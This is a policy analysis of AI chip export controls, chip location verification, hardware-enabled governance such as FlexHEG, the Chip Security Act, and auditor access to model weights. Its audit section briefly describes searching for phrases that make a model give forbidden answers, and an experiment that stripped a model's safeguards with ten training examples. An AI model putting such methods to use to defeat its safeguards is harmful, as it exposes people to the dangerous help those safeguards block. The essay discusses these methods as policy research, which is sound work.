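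"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would need just over a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26, but they could train the model underlying R1 in about four months. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training as it was in 2026 and leaves room for ordinary business, but better training methods will make it less effective, as they would any fixed threshold.

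BIS used an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often keep this procedure for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which was also unusual. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so there are no results yet. The evidence below is about the older controls.

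### The gap in computing power

The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is among China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units on satellite images and calculated that the four buildings with heavy cooling could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips probably filled the three buildings already running. They estimated that these chips were equivalent to 81,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's figure of 7% of Colossus 2's capacity is based on that estimate.

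That estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. But Cottier and Bye searched for other large sites and found only two in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect China to stay far behind until at least 2028.

Huawei lags behind Nvidia mainly because of manufacturing. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance, giving it roughly a twenty-fifth of the total computing power. Huawei can't easily fix this, because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China and Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. The controls on chipmaking equipment have arguably done more to limit China's computing power than the controls on chips.

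Seven percent of the world's largest data centre is still enough to train a large model. At 40% utilisation, 81,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took, in about five weeks. Huawei's software is less mature, so the run might take ten weeks on its chips. The controls have clearly limited how many large models China can train and how many people can use them, but China can still carry out a frontier-sized training run.

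### Smuggled and rented chips

China also has more American chips than the rules were meant to allow. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, together they had more than five times the computing power at Horinger.

The number is an estimate from a statistical model. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, but the total depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. For example, if the known cases added up to 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies the problem at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner that this range accounts for much of the uncertainty.

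But even 200,000 chips would be over twice Horinger's capacity, so the evidence strongly suggests a major failure of enforcement. Part of the reason may have been a lack of will. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, after the story had become a scandal. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require chips to have some form of location verification.

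By 2026, Chinese companies probably got more computing power from renting chips than from smuggling them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a projection from the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The November rule targets this remote access.

Rhodium Group modelled how different policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad.

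| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking does badly | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sales, with rental through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement against smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1, which implies that about half of China's computing power that year would otherwise come through the three channels that enforcement closes. By 2030, the ratio is 5:1 both under loose controls with weak Chinese chipmaking and under strict controls with strong Chinese chipmaking, so by then China's own factories matter about as much as American policy.

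### The gap in models

America's lead over China in AI models is much smaller than its lead in chips. Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American labs were six to nine months ahead and had about seven times the compute. Earlier that year, a Stanford study quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* found that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead". The two judgements are closer than they sound, because a six-month lag can be hard to see on a ten-year chart.

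A rough calculation shows why a large gap in compute gives only a short lead. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as above, and both countries learn the new methods at the same time, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute can match the rival's current model after about thirteen months. Doubling the gap adds less than five months. By this estimate, the strict enforcement in Rhodium Group's second scenario would add less than half a year of delay.

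The actual lag is shorter than thirteen months. Distillation may be part of the reason. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals are catching up by distilling American models without permission. Another, simpler explanation is that export controls affect a whole industry more than a single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model and still lack enough to serve it to a billion people or run thousands of experiments for the next one.

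The controls are not the only reason Chinese labs lag behind American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs were short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without any controls, Chinese labs would probably still have less compute than American ones, though the gap would be smaller by an unknown amount.

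### Military advantage, delay and catastrophe

The evidence for restricting chip sales is strongest when the aim is to delay rivals. China makes far fewer chips than it would with free access to lithography machines, and its labs are several months behind.

Restrictions on chip sales only partly serve the military aim. An army that wants to analyse satellite images or plan an attack needs hundreds of chips, perhaps a few thousand. A thousand chips are about 0.2% of the smuggled total. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* cited a report that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was still getting American chips after years on a US blacklist. Controls work better against uses that need more hardware as they grow, such as watching a whole population or running a great many drones. If wars come to depend on how many AI agents each side can run at once, a ratio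 of 7 to 1 or 12 to 1 will matter a lot.

It is harder to argue that export controls prevent catastrophe than that they serve the other two aims. The most capable models, which are presumably also the most dangerous, are American, and restricting chip sales to China does not make them safer. A delay of six to nine months also does not prevent a Chinese lab from later training a model with the same dangerous ability. Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which lets others run the models themselves.

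The controls could still help indirectly, by giving American developers time to be careful. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much compute, and that a few months' delay at the frontier would leave this advantage mostly intact. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the safety rules under serious discussion would reduce American developers' tenfold advantage by 1 or 2%.

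This argument is good as far as it goes, but it makes safety depend on what the leading country does with its lead. A government that restricts Chinese developers while letting its own race ahead gains a military and commercial advantage, but possibly no safety. Parrack also objects that the plan goes wrong if the United States slows down and the export controls then fail, which is a real worry given that 450,000 chips have been smuggled.

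Anthropic makes a different safety argument, that authoritarian governments would use the best models to automate repression and would shape the rules for everyone else. This may well be right, but Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so the argument itself should count for more than Anthropic's endorsement of it.

### Whether denying chips helps or hinders cooperation

Any AI safety agreement between the United States and China would require each side to believe that the other was complying. Export controls make this easier in some ways and harder in others.

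Restrictions on chip sales give the United States something to trade with China. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that an American slowdown must come with serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint, and access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in return. The restrictions have not made talks impossible either. BIS issued the November rule days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead.

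On the other hand, a government that thinks the United States wants to hold it back permanently will suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. Smuggling also makes an agreement harder to check, because inspectors need to know how many chips each country has. They could count legally sold chips from Nvidia's records, but the owners of smuggled chips have already tried to hide them.

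Rented chips are even easier to supervise, because the company that owns them can see who the customer is and cut off access overnight. The November rule therefore restricts the channel most useful for checking what Chinese developers do. Under Rhodium Group's first scenario, they could still rent chips through American cloud companies, but the American lead would be smaller, perhaps 3 to 1 by 2030. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could reasonably accept that if the cloud companies really did monitor large training runs, but someone worried mainly about military power could not.

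So far there is no evidence that denying chips has brought China closer to a safety agreement, and little evidence that it has pushed China away from one. The controls are better as leverage than as a permanent policy, because they won't lead to a deal if the side imposing them never offers to lift them.

### Lost sales and a separate supply chain

Nvidia and its supporters object first that the restrictions cost the company revenue that would otherwise pay for research. Johnson summarises reports that Nvidia's deals with Megaspeed alone were worth $12 billion. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that further controls would probably limit innovation in the United States.

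While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia loses less than the full price of the chips in a refused sale, because it can sell most of them to someone else. The January 2026 rule's condition about factory capacity is based on that scarcity. If supply catches up with demand, each refused sale will cost Nvidia the full price of a chip.

The stronger objection is that controls push China to build its own supply chain. Its best-known advocate was Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026. On this view, if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, their money will go to Huawei, whereas continued sales would keep them writing software for American chips and give the United States some influence over Chinese AI.

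IFP replies that H200 sales would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its efforts at self-sufficiency. Beijing wants independence from American chips whatever Washington does, and has tried to steer companies away from them. Somala and Bye's findings support this reply for the next few years, because Huawei is short of good lithography machines and having more customers won't get it any. Strict controls on the machines and looser ones on chips would be easier to defend than the reverse.

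The objection is stronger in the longer term. If China has its own complete supply chain in the 2030s, neither American chip rules nor international controls that rely on Nvidia, TSMC or ASML will affect it. The United States may be giving up the best means of controlling AI to gain a few months now. That would be worthwhile only if the next few years turn out to be the dangerous ones.

Critics also argue that chip shortages led Chinese labs to train more efficiently, and that these labs made dangerous models cheaper for everyone by publishing their methods. They may be partly right, but Anthropic also became very efficient despite having plenty of chips, so labs would probably have developed these methods anyway.

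### The burden on third countries

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are under no arms embargo, and most chip buyers there have no connection to China. Under the November rule, a Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor operating in Malaysia can receive without one. That pushes local customers towards the large American companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. BIS also threatens penalties, including import restrictions and further licence requirements, if a government tolerates evasion.

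Other countries have fared better. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates gained easier treatment under US export controls in July 2026, in connection with a partnership that includes a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. Indonesia's government could conclude that it should make a deal with Washington to get chips.

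The administration can answer that diversion through Southeast Asia is well documented. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies and organisations in the region, though that doesn't explain the treatment of Brazil. The exemption for American companies is also practical, because BIS can more easily inspect their records and fine them.

Both answers justify scrutiny of large orders, but not making a university in São Paulo apply for a licence to buy a few dozen chips, which would be useless for frontier training in China. The diffusion rule had faults, but it also had an exception that let limited amounts of computing power go almost anywhere without a licence, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes. BIS could adopt a similar exception for the five countries, with a yearly limit for each buyer so that smugglers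 couldn't split a large order into many small ones. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

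## Judging tracking and control features in chips

After a chip is sold, BIS depends mostly on paperwork, tips and occasional visits to learn whether it went where its export licence allows. Tavenner explains that a chip often passes through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

Features built into a chip could make it possible to track or even control the chip after it is sold. These features vary widely in how intrusive they are. The least intrusive only responds to a signal from a distant server, while the most intrusive stops the chip from working unless someone renews its licence. A good argument for one therefore doesn't justify the other.

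| What the feature does | What an outsider gains | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms location | A rough distance from a known point | Possible with new firmware (the chip's built-in software) |
| Reports use | Counts of operations, or a guess at the kind of work | Cloud companies already hold much of the data; secure counters in chips need research |
| Proves that a workload obeyed a rule | A yes or no about that rule | Needs research |
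| Restricts or disables the chip | Power over whether and how it runs | Needs research |

Policy researchers have written most of the work on these features, and they often describe working products and rough designs in the same terms. Ansari (2026), a computing researcher at the University of Chester, tried to separate the two in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The paper sorts 20 mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most were the least mature. These include counters inside the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and built-in enforcement. The ratings rest on published work, so a company with a secret prototype could be further along.

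### How a ping locates a chip

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip, and the answer arrives 10 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

200 km × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km

Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there, let alone in Shanghai.

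The result is a maximum distance. Cables bend and routers add delay, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. Officials can use the method to rule places out, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, but not to find an exact address. GPS would be more precise, but its signals don't get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

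Faking a ping is harder because nobody can make the signal travel faster. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only means the chip could be farther away, perhaps anywhere on Earth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that such a vague result would look suspicious.

Verifying a chip's location from its response time is harder in places close to China. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under two milliseconds to show that it isn't on the mainland. The same problem arises in northern Vietnam, which has a land border with China.

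The reply also has to come from the right chip. In current schemes, each chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the pings while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, which is encouraging, but a real system would have to tell apart millions of chips despite attempts to fool it.

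Some chips won't respond to location checks. Many legitimate owners keep sensitive machines off the internet, so a missing response doesn't prove smuggling, and someone has to visit to find out the reason. The owners of chips already smuggled into China also have no reason to install the firmware.

### Pings against inspections

The most thorough comparison so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compares five types of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation covers GPS, pings and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

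Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and pings were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. All the others failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

Feldgoise and his colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This isn't very surprising, since an extra ping costs almost nothing, while an extra inspection requires sending someone to a data centre.

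A simulation can vary how often smugglers beat the system, but even ten million scenarios can't show how often they really will. Nobody has yet run a national ping system against real smugglers.

CSET finds that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that reduce their net value and have received too little attention. It expects two benefits from the checks: they would give investigators leads and make smugglers spend money on getting around them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is unknowable how much smuggling this extra cost would deter.

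A lead is also useful only if someone follows it up. The Megaspeed investigation, for example, was reportedly paused, and a ping would not have prevented that. CSET recommends physical inspections to pursue leads. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This matters a good deal, because a chip company that ran the servers would be informing on its own customers.

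### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version, published by the US Congress, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version with a one-year deadline, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set these deadlines, counted from the day the law takes effect:

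- within 210 days, Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose
- within 270 days, it publishes draft regulations
- within one year, it issues the final rule, and exported chips must have a mechanism
- within two years, it completes a study of stronger mechanisms, which it may make compulsory up to two years after that

A "chip security mechanism" can be a ping, but it can also be something outside the chip, such as a periodic audit of the site or a statement from a trusted American company that it still controls all its chips. The amendment bars any requirement to physically change hardware for location checks, and it exempts chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements if they seriously hurt American companies' competitiveness and were against the national interest.

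The flexibility could make violations harder to detect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The March version also required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, investigators might never learn of a failed location check.

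Accounts differ on whether the industry can meet the bill's chip-tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia staff telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia never put this in writing. Both Foster and the association have an interest in the matter, but Nvidia already offers customers a tool that can indicate which country their chips are in.

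The cost looks modest. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from an American think tank, estimated that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's share at $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff at BIS. That figure excludes chip companies' spending to meet export licence conditions. Ten is also a small number of staff, given that smugglers may have moved over 450,000 chips in two years.

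The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that it contains the Act and two other export bills. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) expected a House vote as early as that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the President signs this one in December and Huizenga's deadlines survive, exported chips will need some mechanism by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

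The best argument for the Act may be that it could allow looser export rules, though its supporters seldom lead with this. Huizenga's version would have Commerce consider whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more places under easier rules. A university in São Paulo would find it far easier to answer a location check than to apply for a licence. Location checks would lighten the whole system if they replaced some of the November rule's licence requirements, but would add to the burden if Commerce added them to the existing requirements.

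### Reporting what a chip is used for

Location checks don't show who is using a chip remotely. A chip in a Malaysian data centre can pass every check while a company in Beijing rents it, and such rentals are probably a larger channel for Chinese access to AI chips than smuggling. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore treats who uses a chip and what they use it for as separate things to verify.

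Finding out how chips are used doesn't always require new hardware. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer books, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work uses. Ansari rates these records as usable now, and reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

That accuracy is less impressive if training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company handles 10,000 large jobs, 100 of them training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alarms are false. No one has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

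Counters inside chips would also cover machines that no cloud company runs. The H100 already counts its own operations, but those counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. A determined owner could probably falsify the totals, so secure counters would need new designs.

Even with a perfect count of a chip's operations, a regulator couldn't tell whether the chip was training a new model or answering questions about recipes, because both can use the same number of operations. To enforce a compute threshold, the regulator would also need a record of the connections between chips, to know which thousands of them had worked together. Each addition that lets the regulator verify more also makes the counter more intrusive.

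### Proving that a workload obeyed a rule

Ideally, a developer could prove that it had kept to a limit without showing anyone its data or weights. In one proposal, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, so it can't swap them later. Inspectors then pick a few stretches of the run at random and have them repeated at the developer's own site to check whether one saved copy leads to the next.

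If a tenth of the stretches were false, thirty random checks would have only a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of missing them all. But rounding differs slightly from machine to machine, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a dishonest developer could exploit to some extent. The method also covers only the training that the developer has declared, so it would miss a second run on hidden chips.

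Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would build compliance checks into AI hardware. In the design Ansari describes, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor", which monitors every instruction and all the data that goes in or out. This processor compares the work with an agreed rule, such as a limit on total operations, and issues a signed confirmation if the work complies. The regulator sees little beyond this confirmation. The system is flexible because the parties can load a new rule later without replacing the chip. FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source security designs for the guarantee processor, which would help a suspicious government check it for hidden functions.

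The guarantee processor in a FlexHEG chip could block work that breaks the rule as well as report it. The processor would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the AI chip down.

A rival design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When the allowance is gone, the chip stops until its owner gets a new licence, which makes the design an off-switch. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one enclosure, but the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface.

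A government with a good laboratory could probably get into any enclosure. Ansari therefore argues for tamper evidence, the standard in nuclear verification, where inspectors can tell from a broken seal that somebody has opened the box. This suits a treaty whose members let inspectors in, but it doesn't help with a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, because no inspector will ever look at the seal.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, hopes that if FlexHEG chips enforced safeguards, governments could let anyone download a model's weights, which would help poorer countries that can't train their own models. But Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers stripped a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. No limit on operations would catch a job that small, and many open models run on ordinary computers that wouldn't have these chips.

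The other difficulty is that the hardware would take years to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and four more years for it to spread, which means 2032 at the earliest. By then Chinese factories may be making good chips without it. Training methods will also have improved. Even at a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 2.4×10^23 after five and a half years, which fewer than 80 H100s could finish in ninety days. FlexHEG could still monitor the largest training runs of the 2030s, but it would come too late to keep today's dangerous abilities out of reach. Governments have reason to fund the research now, but they have a stronger reason not to sign a treaty that can't work without the hardware.

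### Whether such features are backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden or built-in way around a system's security. In August 2025 Nvidia declared that its chips have none and should have none. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document for the bill from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that built-in remote control would help hackers and hostile governments and would destroy trust in American technology.

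Nvidia had a pressing reason to say so. On 31 July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, but pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. Those trackers had nothing to do with the chips' design, but a foreign buyer might understandably miss the distinction. The Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, but the proposal was enough to give Beijing a grievance or a pretext.

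Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls, and two government agencies each held half of every device's key so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt them. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the block of data that gave investigators access. Only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a computer could produce a forgery that passed after about 65,536 tries on average. Civil liberties groups and technology companies opposed the scheme, few people bought the devices, and the scheme had ended by 1996.

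Clipper supports Nvidia's case less well than people usually assume. The flaw Blaze found let users keep the encryption and shut the government out. That should worry anyone who expects FlexHEG to hold against a hostile owner, but the flaw didn't let criminals listen in, so it isn't an example of hackers exploiting a backdoor. Clipper's commercial failure is a closer parallel, because a buyer in Jakarta who distrusts Nvidia's chips can increasingly turn to Huawei. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, also warned that tracking could do more harm than good just as Washington was making AI deals with partner countries.

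Supporters of the bill reply that confirming a chip's location is very different from shutting it down. They are right about the technology. A ping reveals a rough distance and can't stop the chip from working. It also doesn't expose the data the chip is processing, whereas Clipper's keys could have exposed such data.

Supporters' legal claim is weaker. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Under the rules of construction in Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section may be read as directing the Secretary of Commerce to require one. This is not a ban, and another clause preserves all the department's other enforcement powers. Commerce must also study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could later make stronger mechanisms compulsory. If supporters mean what they say, they should be willing to add a sentence forbidding the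 department to require remote shutdown under any law.

A location check could also make it easier to shut chips down. Nvidia writes the firmware for its chips, so it could in principle send out an update that disables them, with or without the Act. Today an owner can decline an update. If a chip needed regular updates to keep passing its location checks, an owner that declined them would lose its good standing with BIS, and a government that wanted a shutdown would only have to pressure Nvidia.

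To keep the ping from becoming a kill switch, Nvidia could publish the code that answers it, so that buyers can confirm the code does nothing else, and BIS could respond to a missed ping by sending an inspector, never by turning off the chip.

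## Judging government access to model internals

A chip can pass every location check while it trains a dangerous model. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP, so even an accurate count of the chip's operations looks like weak evidence about the resulting model. Caputo had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Some proposals therefore go beyond the hardware and regulate the model itself.

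Supporters of these controls want outsiders to inspect a model's internals, developers to guard its weights or keep them in the country, and training to stop at limits measured inside the model. A person can accept any one of these demands and reject the others. The first two demands partly conflict, because any inspector with access to the weights could leak them.

### What tests of answers miss

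Most outside testers can only type requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer would. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such tests can't rule out serious faults. A model might refuse ten thousand requests for help with a weapon, then agree to the next because it contains an odd phrase that no tester had tried.

An auditor with the weights can search for that phrase instead of guessing, by calculating how each small change to a request affects the probability of a forbidden answer and keeping the changes that raise it. The auditor can also train the model briefly on harmful examples to find out whether it still has the knowledge that its refusals conceal. A thief would do the same, so tests of the answers alone understate what a stolen model could do.

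Casper and colleagues also ask for the records around a model, such as its training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

Supporters of government access to model internals are right that testing a model's answers can miss faults. But the tools for reading a model's internal activity are still immature, so an auditor with full access can miss faults too. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning to anyone who expects inspectors to certify that a model is safe.

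The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to access general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider. If those aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though the wording is probably wide enough to include them. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules.

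### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In the United States, outsiders have so far had access to model internals by company invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. For the study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

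Several companies later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the best example so far of what this kind of access yields. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave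 it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's capability index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

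That last finding matters a good deal here. An inspector who counted chips and operations would have missed most of the acceleration.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it believed internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In August the company publicly described a large speed-up that had not yet reached twofold. Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but a legislator who read it would have pictured a smaller speed-up and less uncertainty than the private report described.

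Readers of METR's assessment also have to take much of it on trust, because they can't check the reasoning behind its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR reports Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the information could add to the risk from faster AI progress. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

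METR relied almost entirely on records and interviews. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it hardly needed the weights for this question. A regulator with the same question could start with a company's records without having the company hand over its weights.

The arrangement's weakness is that it is voluntary. A company that invites evaluators in can stop inviting them, and xAI was not among the four companies in METR's pilot. A law could instead require the largest developers to admit an evaluator, and let a regulator read whatever the company removes from the published version. Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are that some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep the evidence from criminals and rivals, but much weaker reasons to keep it from an official with a duty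 of confidentiality.

### Keeping weights from theft and export

A model's weights are an ordinary, fairly small computer file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would transfer over a one-gigabit internet connection in under two hours.

A developer can make theft harder by limiting who has access to the weights and how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. If those servers could send out only one megabyte per second, copying the Llama file would take more than nine days, giving security staff time to notice the theft. Developers already want to protect their property, but liability gives them too little reason to spend on this, as it does with other precautions. A duty to secure the weights would correct that with very little intrusion.

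The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went further by controlling exports of model weights as well as chips. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and a group of close allies. The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download. It also sensibly exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since rivals could already get a better model for free. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

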